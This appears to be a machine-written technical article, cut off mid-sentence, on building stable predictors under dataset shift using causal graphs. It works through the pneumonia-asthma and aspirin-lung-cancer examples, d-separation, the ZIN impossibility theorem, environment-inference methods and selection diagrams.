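# Stable prediction from one training set with the help of a causal graph

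## The problem and the causal terms it needs

A predictive model learns statistical associations between inputs and a target, such as between a patient's records and the patient's risk of death. Some of these associations hold almost anywhere, but others hold only in the hospital, year or population that supplied the data, and a model that relies on those predicts badly elsewhere. Researchers call the difference between the training data and the data a model is later used on *dataset shift*. One line of work on dataset shift uses causal knowledge. A modeller who knows which processes produced the data, and which of them are likely to change, can often work out before deployment which associations are safe to use.

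*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a well-known example of the failure. A project in the mid-1990s tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. A less accurate system, which produced readable if-then rules, learned a rule that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death, although doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor.

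The rule was nevertheless true of the data. Patients with asthma who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to the intensive care unit (ICU), and the treatment there worked so well that they died less often than other patients. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) is a little more cautious, presenting this explanation as one the doctors thought was probably true. The doctors also thought that people with asthma notice trouble with their breathing early and seek care sooner. In both explanations, the low death rate depended on prompt and aggressive care. The model was meant to help decide who got that care, so it might have kept asthmatic patients out of hospital because earlier patients with asthma had done well there. The team gave up the neural networks and used logistic regression, which had learned the same association, but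 as a single visible weight that they could correct by hand.

People can correct a model by hand only if they notice the problem. When Caruana and colleagues later fitted a newer kind of readable model to 14,199 patients from the project, asthma again appeared protective, and so did a history of chest pain, which the old rule learner had not found. However, Caruana points out that an insurer who wants to forecast deaths under existing care should use the association.

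Other medical models have also learned to rely on the practices of the hospitals that supplied their training data. *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-Stable Learning Algorithms* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) describes a model of three-year mortality for which, in 68% of laboratory tests, the timing of the order predicted death better than the result did. It also describes a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays that lost much of its accuracy at new medical centres. The detector had learned from the orientation and colouring of the images, which depend on local equipment and technicians' preferences.

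### Why a held-out test set misses the fault

The usual check on a model is to split the data at random, train on one part and measure accuracy on the other. Caruana and colleagues trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the remaining 4,352. Their readable model reached an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived. That score gives no evidence against the asthma term. The test patients had gone through the same admission practices as the training patients, so low risk was also the right prediction for test patients with asthma.

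Suppose a hospital sends 90% of its asthmatic pneumonia patients to the ICU, where 5% of them die, and that 30% die with ordinary care. Their overall death rate is then 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%, which is below the 10.9% that the project recorded for all its patients. The death rate will be roughly 7.5% in any large random subset of this hospital's records. If another hospital has the same death rates for each kind of care but sends only 10% of such patients to the ICU, their overall death rate is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 30% = 27.5%.

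Cho (2024), in *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning*, states the assumption behind the check. The average error on held-out data estimates the error in use if p(x, y), the distribution of inputs and targets that produced the training data, equals q(x, y), the distribution in use. A random split gives the training and held-out parts the same distribution, so the check can expose a model that has memorised the noise in its training sample, but it cannot test whether q equals p.

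### Environments, mechanisms and graphs

An *environment* is a setting with its own joint distribution of the variables, such as a hospital, a season, a study, or one hospital in one season. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of clinics that want to predict severe dementia two years ahead. The clinics record whether each patient takes donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. A conservative clinic prescribes it only when symptoms are advanced, so in that clinic's data a prescription is a sign that severe dementia is near. In a clinic that prescribes at the first symptoms, a prescription is much weaker evidence, and a model trained on the conservative clinic's data will overstate the risk.

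These clinics differ in one *mechanism*, the process that generates a variable from its direct causes. The mechanism of a variable V is written P(V | pa(V)), where pa(V), the "parents" of V, are its direct causes. Here the mechanism that differs is P(donepezil | symptoms). Subbaswamy and colleagues define a *mechanism shift* as an arbitrary change in such a distribution.

A *causal graph* is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, without loops. When the graph includes all the common causes, the joint distribution is the product of the mechanisms:

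P(V₁, …, Vₙ) = P(V₁ | pa(V₁)) × … × P(Vₙ | pa(Vₙ)).

Much of what follows relies on this formula because it splits the distribution into factors that can change separately. A new prescription policy replaces only one factor, but it may alter many of the associations that a model could learn.

Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, apply this to the asthma case. Asthma affects admission to the ICU, admission affects survival, and the admission policy P(ICU | asthma) is the mechanism that changes when the model moves from hospitalised patients to triage. They argue that if the data had included ICU status, the probability of death given pneumonia, asthma and ICU status would have been the same under any admission policy. In the invented figures above, these probabilities are the 5% and the 30%, and neither depends on how many patients go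 to the ICU. The argument depends on the graph being correct. If doctors also chose ICU patients by how ill they looked, and the data didn't record this, a change of policy would change the mix of patients in the ICU and therefore the 5%.

Severity would then be a *confounder*, a common cause of two variables that makes them associated even if neither influences the other. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2019) gives the example of a hospital that wants to diagnose lung cancer from whether a patient has chest pain and whether the patient takes aspirin. Cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking raises the risk of both lung cancer and heart disease, and doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers because of the heart disease. Aspirin and lung cancer are therefore associated, although in this graph neither causes the other, and the strength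 of the association depends on how each hospital prescribes. The records omit smoking, and a graph can represent an unobserved common cause like this with a two-headed arrow, lung cancer ↔ aspirin. The modeller has to know that a common cause exists, but not what it is.

A *collider* is the reverse, a common effect of two variables. In an example from *Reevaluating the protective effect of smoking on preeclampsia risk*, smoking and pre-eclampsia (a disorder of pregnancy marked by high blood pressure) can both lead to kidney disease. Looking only at women with kidney disease creates an association between smoking and pre-eclampsia that their common effect does not create in the whole population. If a woman in that group has never smoked, something else must have caused her kidney disease, and pre-eclampsia becomes more likely, so smoking can look protective.

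*Selection* arises when entry into the dataset depends on the variables under study. Hospital records, for example, contain people whom a general practitioner thought ill enough to refer. Butler and colleagues warn that a model built on such records may misjudge risk in primary care, where patients are usually at an earlier stage of disease. A causal graph can show selection as an extra node, "appears in the data", with arrows from whatever affects admission. If two variables affect this node, it is a collider, and it has the same value in every row of the dataset. A dataset from a kidney clinic would therefore contain the misleading link between smoking and pre-eclampsia before anyone fitted a model.

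A *spurious association* is a statistical link with the target that comes from confounding, selection or a changeable mechanism and may not hold in a new environment. Cho leaves open whether a predictor should avoid every non-causal association or only the unstable ones. Avoiding the unstable ones is enough for someone who wants to predict but not intervene, because an association through a common cause is useful as long as the mechanisms behind it don't change.

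### d-separation

A graph also determines which variables can be associated, and *d-separation* is the rule for working this out from the arrows. A path is any sequence of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Paths are either open or closed, and only open paths can carry association. Conditioning on a variable means comparing only cases that share its value, and its effect on a path depends on how the path's arrows meet at that variable.

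| Type of path | Example | Without conditioning on the middle variable | Conditioning on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | asthma → intensive care → death | open | closed |
| Fork | lung cancer ← smoking → aspirin | open | closed |
| Collider | lung cancer → chest pain ← aspirin | closed | open |

In the collider row, conditioning on chest pain opens the path between aspirin use and cancer. Among patients with chest pain, those who took aspirin are more likely to have a serious cause, such as cancer, because their pain persisted despite the drug. Conditioning on an effect of the collider, such as a request for stronger painkillers, also opens the path, because it is indirect evidence of chest pain.

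*Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) gives the general definition, which covers longer paths and sets of variables. A set Z blocks a path if Z contains a non-collider on the path, or if the path has a collider that is not in Z and has no descendants in Z (descendants are the variables reached by following the arrows from it). Z d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them.

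In the lung cancer example, two paths connect cancer and aspirin. The fork through smoking is open, and no recorded variable can close it. The path through chest pain opens only when the model uses chest pain as an input. A standard classifier that uses both chest pain and aspirin as inputs relies on both paths, one of which runs through the hospital's prescription policy.

Inferring independences in the data from the graph requires the *Markov assumption*. As *Since Faithfulness Fails* (2025) states it, if Z d-separates X from Y in the graph, then X and Y are independent given Z in the distribution. The converse, that every independence in the data reflects a d-separation, is a separate assumption called *faithfulness*. Faithfulness can fail, as in a case Cho constructs where one variable raises another along one route and lowers it by the same amount along a second, so the two are not associated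 in the data.

### The do operator

Conditioning on aspirin selects the patients who happened to get it, whereas intervening on aspirin means giving or withholding it regardless of anything about the patient. The *do operator* expresses an intervention, with do(A = a) forcing the variable A to the value a. This deletes every arrow into A from the graph and keeps the others. It also deletes the factor P(A | pa(A)) from the product formula and replaces A with a in the remaining factors.

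Let T be lung cancer, A aspirin and K smoking. With the sums running over smokers and non-smokers,

P(T | A = a) = Σₖ P(T | k) P(k | a), where P(k | a) = P(a | k) P(k) / P(a),

P(T | do(A = a)) = Σₖ P(T | k) P(k) = P(T).

The prescription policy P(a | k) affects the conditional probability but not the interventional one. For example, suppose 30% of patients smoke, and 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers have lung cancer. At a hospital that gives aspirin to 80% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers, about 8% of aspirin takers have lung cancer. At a hospital that gives aspirin to 20% of patients regardless of whether they smoke, 3.7% of aspirin takers do. The interventional probability is 3.7% at both hospitals.

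For prediction, nobody has to run the experiment, because the intervention is a calculation of what the distribution would be if the policy had played no part. A distribution is *identifiable* if one can compute it from the distribution of the observed data, given the graph. P(T | do(A = a)) is identifiable because it equals the plain frequency of lung cancer, but in other graphs an unobserved common cause can make an interventional distribution impossible to recover.

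### The task

No method can protect a model against every conceivable change. Cho argues this by considering a yes-or-no target in an environment where all the probabilities are reversed, so that q(y | x) = 1 − p(y | x). The more closely a model fits the training distribution, the worse it does in that environment. Any guarantee must therefore first limit the environments it covers.

The limit here is causal. All the environments share one causal graph, and they differ only in the mechanisms of certain declared variables, the *mutable variables*. Those mechanisms may change in any way and by any amount, while all the others stay fixed. The modeller has one dataset, from one of these environments, and some knowledge of the graph. There are no data from the place of deployment, labelled or unlabelled. What the modeller wants is a *stable predictor*, one built on a distribution of the target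 that is the same in every environment of the family, and among stable predictors an accurate one. A common yardstick is the *worst-case risk*, the largest expected error over all the environments. (Methods that compare data from several environments pursue a similar aim with less prior knowledge and more data.)

This differs from *adaptation*, which uses data from the new environment to adjust the model. Cho's example is a diagnostic model for COVID-19 trained in the winter of 2021, when infection was rampant. In the winter of 2024 it would overestimate everyone's risk, and a fresh estimate of how common the disease is, from surveys or rapid tests, would correct much of the error. It makes sense to use such data when they exist, but often they do not exist before the model goes live. Butler and colleagues add that privacy rules or a lack of computing power can rule out retraining afterwards.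 Adaptation can also correct for the wrong difference. Butler and colleagues describe a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators reweight the training data to resemble the new patients, but this hardly helps, because the two hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient.

Another approach, *distributionally robust optimisation*, also needs no data from the new environment. It minimises the worst expected error over all distributions q within a set distance δ of the training distribution p. Cho objects that the choice of δ, and of the distance itself, usually has no basis in the problem. Subbaswamy and colleagues, in the paper with the aspirin example, object that the guarantee does not cover shifts larger than δ. Admission and prescription policies change by large amounts. For example, a hospital can go from sending nearly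 all asthmatic patients to the ICU to sending hardly any, while the biology stays the same. A small δ allows slight changes in everything but excludes this large change in policy. The bound matters less if shifts are weak, and Butler and colleagues note that many different strategies then work well. The causal approach tolerates changes of any size, but only in the mechanisms that the modeller has declared may change.

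## Why one dataset cannot show which associations are stable

A dataset may pool records from several hospitals or years, with hidden differences between them. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proved that no algorithm can, in general, detect those differences and drop the associations that vary, however large the dataset. A modeller therefore cannot rely on such an algorithm in place of causal knowledge.

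### Two processes with the same data

Their example has two binary features, X₁ and X₂, and a binary label Y that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The pooled data look like this:

| X₁ equals Y | X₂ equals Y | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.6375 |
| yes | no | 0.1125 |
| no | yes | 0.2125 |
| no | no | 0.0375 |

Half of the data come from each of two environments, but nobody recorded which row came from which.

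In one process that fits these data, X₁ causes the label. Y copies X₁ with probability 0.75 in both environments. X₂ is an effect of the label, and copies Y with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other, which is 0.85 on average. Given Y, the errors in the two copies are independent, so the probabilities multiply:

- both equal Y: 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375
- only X₁ equals Y: 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125
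- only X₂ equals Y: 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125
- neither equals Y: 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375

The other process reverses the roles of X₁ and X₂. X₂ causes the label Y, which copies X₂ with probability 0.85 in both environments. X₁ is an effect of Y and copies it with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.7 in the other. The pooled rates are again 0.75 for X₁ and 0.85 for X₂, so the four products are the same.

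The choice between the processes matters in a third environment where the effect matches the label only 10% of the time. If X₁ is the cause, a model that predicts Y from X₁ is right 75% of the time there, and a model that uses X₂ is right 10% of the time. If X₂ is the cause, the model that uses X₂ is right 85% of the time and the other is right 10% of the time. More rows would not help, because both processes produce the same probabilities in the table. Tests of independence would not help either, because the graphs X₁ → Y → X₂ and X₂ → Y → X₁ both imply only that X₁ and X₂ are independent given Y. A column recording each row's environment would show which feature is the cause, because the cause would match the label at the same rate in every environment, while the effect's rate would vary.

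### The general theorem

Lin and colleagues call the direct causes of the label Y its stable features, Xᵥ, and the remaining features spurious, Xₛ. Their Theorem 1 assumes that Y is a function of Xᵥ and independent noise, that the observed input is a one-to-one function of Xᵥ and Xₛ, that the data mix several environments, and that P(Xₛ, Y) ≠ 0. Under these assumptions, there is always another way to divide the features that generates exactly the same distribution of inputs and labels but includes at least one spurious feature among the supposed causes.

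The proof relies on the fact that one can factor a joint distribution in any order. With a single stable feature,

P(Xᵥ, Xₛ, Y) = P(Xₛ) × P(Y | Xₛ) × P(Xᵥ | Y, Xₛ).

The right-hand side can be read as a process that generates Xₛ first, then the label from Xₛ, then Xᵥ from both. Each factor can represent a mechanism, because a function of the conditioning variables and a uniform random number can reproduce any conditional distribution. When there are several stable features, the proof exchanges only one of them for the spurious features.

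The theorem places no limit on how contrived the functions in the swapped recipe can be, so a modeller with good reason to rule out some kinds of function may be able to reject the recipe. The general proof shows only that the swapped recipe matches the pooled distribution, and doesn't construct separate environments for it as the binary example does. The theorem also covers only data that consist of inputs and labels, so it doesn't settle what a modeller can do with a little more information.

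### Inferring environments from pooled data

Several methods look for stable features in pooled data anyway, and they often work. The theorem implies that each must rely on a further assumption about which features are spurious.

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, proposed EIIL. It first trains an ordinary classifier as a reference model. It then divides the training examples between two artificial environments so that, among examples with the same reference prediction, label frequencies differ as much as possible between the two. It then trains a new model with a method that uses environment labels, such as invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features that support the same best classifier in every environment. If the reference model uses only a spurious feature, the most extreme division puts the examples where that feature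 matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. This makes the feature look as unstable as possible, so the final model avoids it.

EIIL therefore depends on ordinary training picking up the spurious feature rather than the stable one. Creager and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, and it does no harm on some datasets. One example is Waterbirds, a collection of composite photographs in which most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. Accuracy on the worst-classified group was 60.3% for ordinary training, 78.7% for EIIL, and 84.6% for a method given the group labels.

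*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) makes a different assumption, that the spurious attribute is easier to learn than the right one, so a network learns it first. The method trains two networks side by side. The first has a loss function that favours examples already easy for it, which should make it rely on the spurious attribute. The second gives more weight to the examples that the first gets wrong. The evidence for the assumption comes from an experiment with coloured digits in which colour and digit nearly always went together. A network trained to name the digit was 50.3% accurate on balanced test data, compared with 96.4% for one trained on balanced data. A network trained to name the colour was 99.97% accurate, so the misleading association hurt only when it was the easier one to learn. Nam and colleagues fairly describe the assumption as a form of human knowledge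 that is easy to supply, but the data do not contain that knowledge.

Lin and colleagues tested both methods on a pair of image datasets built to match the binary example. In the usual benchmark, the shape of a handwritten digit determines the label, with 25% noise, and colour is spurious. In their variant, colour determines the label, with 15% noise, and shape is spurious. The spurious feature matched the label in only 10% of test images. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

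| Method | Environment labels | Shape stable: training | Shape stable: test | Colour stable: training | Colour stable: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 86.4 | 14.5 | 86.3 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | no | 72.5 | 67.2 | 74.0 | 17.8 |
| Learning from failure | no | 76.7 | 21.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| IRM | yes | 71.4 | 66.4 | 84.9 | 84.7 |
| Ordinary training on the stable feature only | no | 75.2 | 72.1 | 85.0 | 85.0 |

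EIIL's accuracy fell from 67.2% to 17.8% when colour became the stable feature. The training accuracies help to explain why. Each of the first three methods has almost the same training accuracy on the two datasets, as expected, because the pooled training data have the same distribution and these methods use no other information. Colour is the better predictor in both datasets, so ordinary training relies on it and EIIL then discards it, whether or not it is stable. Learning from failure relied mostly on colour each time, so it failed on the usual benchmark even though colour is easy to learn. Only IRM, which had the environment labels, did well on both datasets.

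An experiment by Creager and colleagues supports this explanation. They varied the label noise in the usual benchmark. When it was below 10%, shape predicted the label better than colour did, ordinary training produced a model that relied on shape, and EIIL failed. When they replaced the reference model with one hand-coded to use only colour, in effect supplying the knowledge of which feature was spurious, EIIL worked at every noise level. Tuning can also supply such knowledge. On a dataset of online comments, they chose each method's settings by its accuracy on the group it predicted worst in a validation set, which requires group labels.

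*Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) relies on how much the associations vary. The method first sorts the data into clusters, each with its own relationship between inputs and label. It then selects the features whose relationship with the label is similar in all the clusters, reclusters the data using the remaining features, and repeats. It assumes that the hidden sources differ mainly in how the spurious features relate to the label, and that the stable features predict as well across sources as within one. If subgroups differ most in some other way, the clusters will reflect that difference instead. Liu and colleagues say that the problem is impossible without prior knowledge or structural assumptions. In their own tests on insurance, income and house-price data, the method did best in 16 of 18 test environments.

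Recorded environments can be too coarse, which is a good reason to look for hidden ones. Suppose there are two albums of cat and dog photographs. In both, 90% of the cats are by water and 90% of the dogs are on grass. Most of the cat pictures in one album carry the signature of a photographer called Irma, and most of those in the other carry Eric's. Comparing the albums shows that the signature is unstable, but the background still looks like a reliable sign of a cat. Showing that the background is unstable too would require a finer division that separates pictures with typical backgrounds from those with untypical ones.

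Newer methods make similar choices. *Signal Is Harder To Learn Than Bias* (2023) assumes what its title states, training a biased classifier on the easy examples and giving the hard ones more weight. *BiasEdit* (2026) treats an attribute with high mutual information, a measure of statistical dependence, as the bias. A rule that flags the stronger of two associations would flag X₂ under both processes in the binary example, and would be wrong under one of them. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) generates environments by transforming the data, so the knowledge comes from the choice of transformations. For example, changing the colours in an image is useful only to someone who already believes that colour should not matter.

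### Using an auxiliary variable

Lin and colleagues propose ZIN, a method that needs less information than environment labels provide. It uses an *auxiliary variable* Z, recorded with each example, that carries some information about the hidden environments. For a photograph, Z might be the time or place it was taken.

The method learns three things together: a selection of features Φ, a classifier ω, and a function ρ that uses Z alone to assign each example, wholly or partly, to one of K environments. Let R(ω, Φ) be the average loss over all the data and Rₖ the part of it that falls in environment k. The objective is

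min over ω, Φ of max over ρ, ω₁, …, ω_K of R(ω, Φ) + λ Σₖ [Rₖ(ω, Φ) − Rₖ(ωₖ, Φ)].

Each ωₖ is a classifier fitted to environment k alone. If it has a lower loss there than the shared classifier ω, the selected features relate to the label differently in that environment, and the difference in loss becomes a penalty with weight λ. Maximising over ρ gives the division of the data that makes this penalty largest, and the minimisation gives features that do well even under that division.

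Whether the method finds the stable features depends on two conditions, where H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known:

1. No division based on Z adds information about the label once the stable features are known: H(Y | Xᵥ, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | Xᵥ) for every ρ.
2. For each spurious feature, some division based on Z does add information: H(Y | Xₛ) − H(Y | Xₛ, ρ(Z)) ≥ C for some ρ and some C > 0.

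Suppose that in the binary example X₁ is the cause, the two environments are an early and a late period, and Z records which period a row comes from. Y copies X₁ at the same rate in both periods, so Z adds nothing to X₁ and the first condition holds. Given X₂, the uncertainty about Y is 0.610 bits without Z and 0.595 bits with it, so the second condition holds too. Because this difference is so small, λ has to exceed about 24 before X₁ alone scores better than both features together.

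Both conditions together are sufficient for ZIN to select exactly the stable features, provided that λ is suitable, the classifiers are flexible enough, every feature adds some information about the label, and adding another feature does not cancel the penalty on a spurious one. Both conditions are also necessary. If the first fails, some other selection scores better than the stable features, and if the second fails, ZIN can include a spurious feature without penalty. The proof for the second condition also assumes that features which are stable separately are stable together. A version of the guarantee covers linear mixtures of features, but none covers general neural networks.

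The first condition rules out building Z from the data the model already has. If ρ could depend on the label, it could put all the examples with Y = 1 in one environment and the rest in another, and then even a true cause would look unstable. Lin and colleagues show that the condition fails whenever each example can be assigned to an environment freely, as in EIIL. In graph terms, Z must not be a direct cause or an effect of the label, and the stable features must d-separate Z from the label. Checking this requires some knowledge of the graph, but not the whole graph.

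In a simulation, a spurious feature matched the label in 99.9% of cases in the first half of the period and 70% in the second, while the stable feature matched it in 90% throughout. ZIN, using time as Z, reached 85.4% accuracy in the worst test environment, compared with 85.5% for IRM with the true environments. Ordinary training reached 57.3%, heterogeneous risk minimisation 50.0% and EIIL 16.8%. In a test on house prices, the models were trained on houses built up to 1950 and tested on later ones. ZIN's mean squared error on the later houses was 0.33, compared with 0.48 for ordinary training, although its training error was twice as high. Giving EIIL the year of construction as well did not improve its results.

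The choice of Z mattered in the other tests. In a test that classified land cover from satellite data, with Africa held out for testing, accuracy was 66.1% with location as Z and 62.5% with climate variables. The climate variables help to predict land cover itself, which violates the first condition. EIIL, which used neither, reached 64.8%. In a test on photographs of faces, the label was whether the person was smiling, and the spurious feature was gender. Worst-case accuracy rose from 47.6% with one auxiliary attribute to 67.3% with seven. However, one of the seven was high cheekbones, which is plausibly an effect of smiling, so this result does not clearly support the theory.

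### Attempts to weaken the result

In *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2023) automatically search the recorded features for a Z that is independent of the label. Under faithfulness, such a feature cannot be an effect of the label, so the stable features d-separate it from the label, as the first condition requires. The modeller no longer has to choose Z, but the data must contain a feature that is independent of the label and yet reveals how the spurious associations vary. The binary example contains no such feature, so this method does not break the tie there.

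Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, prove a similar impossibility for data such as molecules, where each input is a network of connected parts. They argue that two assumptions resolve the counterexample in *ZIN*. Every spurious part must vary in its relation to the label, and the stable and spurious parts must differ in how strongly they relate to it. However, both processes in the binary example meet these assumptions, because in both X₂ has the stronger association in every environment and the effect's match rate varies across environments. The assumptions alone therefore cannot distinguish the two processes. The theorem behind their method also assumes that an assistant model splits the data so that the spurious parts in the two halves share no information once the label is known. Any ability to distinguish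 the processes must come from this premise. In the hardest of four artificial datasets, the method reached 72.5% accuracy, against 42.7% for ordinary training, but no two of the four datasets had the same association strengths with the stable and spurious roles exchanged.

More recent work has found difficulties even with environment labels. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) use a number γ to measure how differently the environments perturb the spurious features. If γ is zero, the stable part of the input can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. If γ is positive and the environments vary in enough directions, identification becomes possible, and in one class of models the sample size needed is proportional to 1/γ². A few very different environments can therefore be more useful than many similar ones. Zhou, Li and colleagues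 also construct cases where an exhaustive search would find the stable part from a moderate amount of data but, if another search problem is as hard as they assume, no efficient algorithm can. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) adds that, without further assumptions, a feature set can pass a test of stability across environments even if it omits some causes of the target or includes some of its effects.

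### Knowledge that can break the tie

A modeller can use outside information, such as environment labels, a well-chosen auxiliary variable or a recorded confounder, to choose between explanations of the same data. In an example from *Invariant Feature Extraction Through Conditional Independence and the Optimal Transport Barycenter Problem* (2025), the correlation between a confounder Z and the label Y changes between environments. The inputs are X₁ = Z + noise and X₂ = Y − Z + noise. Z cancels out when they are added, leaving Y plus noise, so the sum relates to the label in the same way in every environment. The modeller can find this combination from a single environment, but has to know that Z is the variable to remove. Data on a related task can also help. *Invariance Learning based on Label Hierarchy* combines data from one environment for the target task with data from several environments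 for a coarser version of the label.

Causal knowledge can show which associations are stable without further data. This knowledge may be a full graph with the mutable variables marked, a graph with some arrows undetermined, one known cause of the target, or only the direction between label and input, and some of these settle more than others. In the binary example, knowing that X₁ causes the label is enough to choose between the two processes, and so is knowing that the mechanism of X₂ may change. Knowing only that one feature is a cause and the other an effect is not enough, because that is true of both processes.

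## Reading stability from a causal graph

The most complete form of causal knowledge is a full causal graph on which the modeller has marked the mechanisms that may change. Before fitting any model, the modeller can trace paths in this graph to work out which features are safe to use.

### Selection diagrams

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, set out the *selection diagram* as a notation for this. They wanted to know when the result of an experiment in one population, such as a trial in Los Angeles, also holds in another, such as New York. The two populations share a causal graph. The diagram adds a square node S with an arrow into a variable V wherever the mechanism of V might differ between them, either because V responds differently to its causes or because unrecorded influences on V have a different distribution. Moving from one population to the other means changing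 the values of the S nodes. If a variable has no S node, the modeller assumes that its mechanism is the same in both populations.

The S nodes of a selection diagram are different from the "appears in the data" node that represents selection into a dataset. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) points out that S nodes have only outgoing arrows, while a node for sample selection has only incoming ones.

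In *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy and colleagues adapted selection diagrams to prediction. Their S nodes point to the mutable variables, and the diagram doesn't specify a particular second population. A set of observed features Z is a *stable feature set* for the target T if P(T | Z) is the same in every environment that the diagram allows.

P(T | Z) is stable if Z d-separates T from every selection node. By the Markov assumption, T is then independent of S given Z, so P(T | Z, S = s) is the same for every value s. Pearl and Bareinboim use a similar test for whether a treatment effect carries over without adjustment, but they first delete the arrows into the treatment. A predictor involves no treatment, so no arrows need to be deleted. If a path between T and a selection node stays open, some change in a mutable mechanism will alter P(T | Z), although the change at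 any one hospital may be too small to matter.

### The pneumonia graph

Suppose that asthma affects both admission to intensive care and death, that admission affects death, and that the admission policy varies, so that S points at admission. Every patient has pneumonia. Two paths lead from S to death:

- S → intensive care → death
- S → intensive care ← asthma → death

A model that uses only asthma leaves the chain through intensive care open, which is why the death rate of asthmatic patients differed so much between the two invented hospitals described earlier. Using no features leaves the same chain open, because the overall death rate also depends on who gets intensive care. Without a record of admission to intensive care, no feature set is stable.

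Conditioning on admission alone does not make the prediction stable either. It closes the chain but opens the path through asthma, because admission is a collider on that path. If a hospital starts sending more asthmatic patients to intensive care, the mix of patients there changes, and so does their death rate. Conditioning on both admission and asthma closes both paths, because asthma blocks the path that admission opened. The graph therefore supports the claim by Subbaswamy and colleagues that a record of intensive care would have made a stable prediction possible. At triage nobody yet knows whether a patient will go to intensive care, but the model can give the risk for each option.

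### The lung cancer graph

In the lung cancer example, unrecorded smoking causes both cancer and aspirin use, and cancer and aspirin both affect chest pain. Prescribing policy varies, so S points to aspirin. There are again two paths from S to the target.

The table shows whether each path is open for each possible set of features. The last two columns give the risk of cancer for patients who have the listed features, based on the earlier figures for smoking, cancer and the two prescribing policies. The calculations also assume that, without aspirin, chest pain affects 80% of patients with cancer and 20% of patients without it, and that aspirin halves both rates.

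| Features used | S → aspirin ← smoking → cancer | S → aspirin → chest pain ← cancer | Risk if smokers get more aspirin | Risk if all get aspirin equally often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | closed | closed | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| aspirin | open | closed | 8.0% | 3.7% |
| chest pain | open | open | 10.7% | 13.3% |
| aspirin and chest pain | open | closed | 25.7% | 13.3% |

Aspirin is a collider on the path through smoking, so using it as a feature opens that path. Chest pain is an effect of aspirin, so using chest pain opens the same path, as well as the path on which chest pain is the collider. Using both features closes the path through chest pain but leaves the one through smoking open. Only the empty feature set is stable, and a model based on it predicts the same 3.7% risk for every patient.

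This result is poor because cancer and aspirin affect chest pain in the same way at every hospital. Conditioning on chest pain cannot make use of that fixed mechanism, but a calculation based on a hypothetical intervention on aspirin can. Recording smoking would also solve the problem. If the model uses smoking, aspirin and chest pain together, smoking blocks one path and aspirin blocks the other, so all three features are safe. The graph can therefore show which missing variable is worth collecting.

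Subbaswamy and colleagues drew a graph of the same shape for the pneumonia detector that relied on the style of chest X-rays. In this graph, the hospital department replaces smoking, the image style replaces aspirin, and the X-ray replaces chest pain. If the department is recorded, a model can safely use all three.

The empty set is stable in the lung cancer graph only because the graph has no S node at smoking. If the proportion of smokers also varies, the path S → smoking → cancer is open, and no recorded variable can close it. With 50% smokers instead of 30%, the overall risk of cancer rises from 3.7% to 5.5%. Recording smoking would also solve this problem.

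### Marking arrows instead of variables

In *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-Stable Learning Algorithms*, Subbaswamy and colleagues mark the arrows that may change as unstable. If a variable's whole mechanism may change, every arrow into it is unstable. An open path that contains an unstable arrow is an *active unstable path*. They prove that P(T | Z) is stable if no active unstable path runs from Z to T and the mechanism of T is stable.

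In the lung cancer graph, the unstable arrow is smoking → aspirin. A model that uses aspirin relies on the path aspirin ← smoking → cancer, which contains this arrow. A model that uses only chest pain relies on the path chest pain ← aspirin ← smoking → cancer, which also contains it.

The condition on T's own mechanism is necessary because a change in that mechanism can alter P(T | Z) even if every other mechanism stays fixed. Suppose a symptom occurs in 80% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. If 5% of people have the disease, about 30% of those with the symptom have it. If only 1% of people have the disease, the figure falls to about 7%. In a selection diagram, this kind of change appears as an arrow S → T. No feature lies between S and T to block the arrow's effect, so no stable feature set exists if the target is mutable.

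The two tests are meant to be equivalent, but the arrow test, when read literally, can classify an unstable prediction as stable. In the pneumonia graph, the unstable arrow is asthma → intensive care. If the model uses no features, there are no paths from Z to T, so P(death) passes the arrow test even though the overall death rate depends on the admission policy. The selection-node test is safer. It correctly classifies P(death) as unstable because the path S → intensive care → death is open.

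### Three kinds of shift

An S node allows any change in a mechanism, but some methods assume a more limited change. Subbaswamy and colleagues distinguish three kinds of shift, which patients' aspirin doses can illustrate.

A *mechanism shift* is the arbitrary change assumed so far. For example, one hospital might prescribe aspirin based on smoking status, another based on age, and a third hardly at all.

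A *mean shift* changes only the constant in a linear equation for V:

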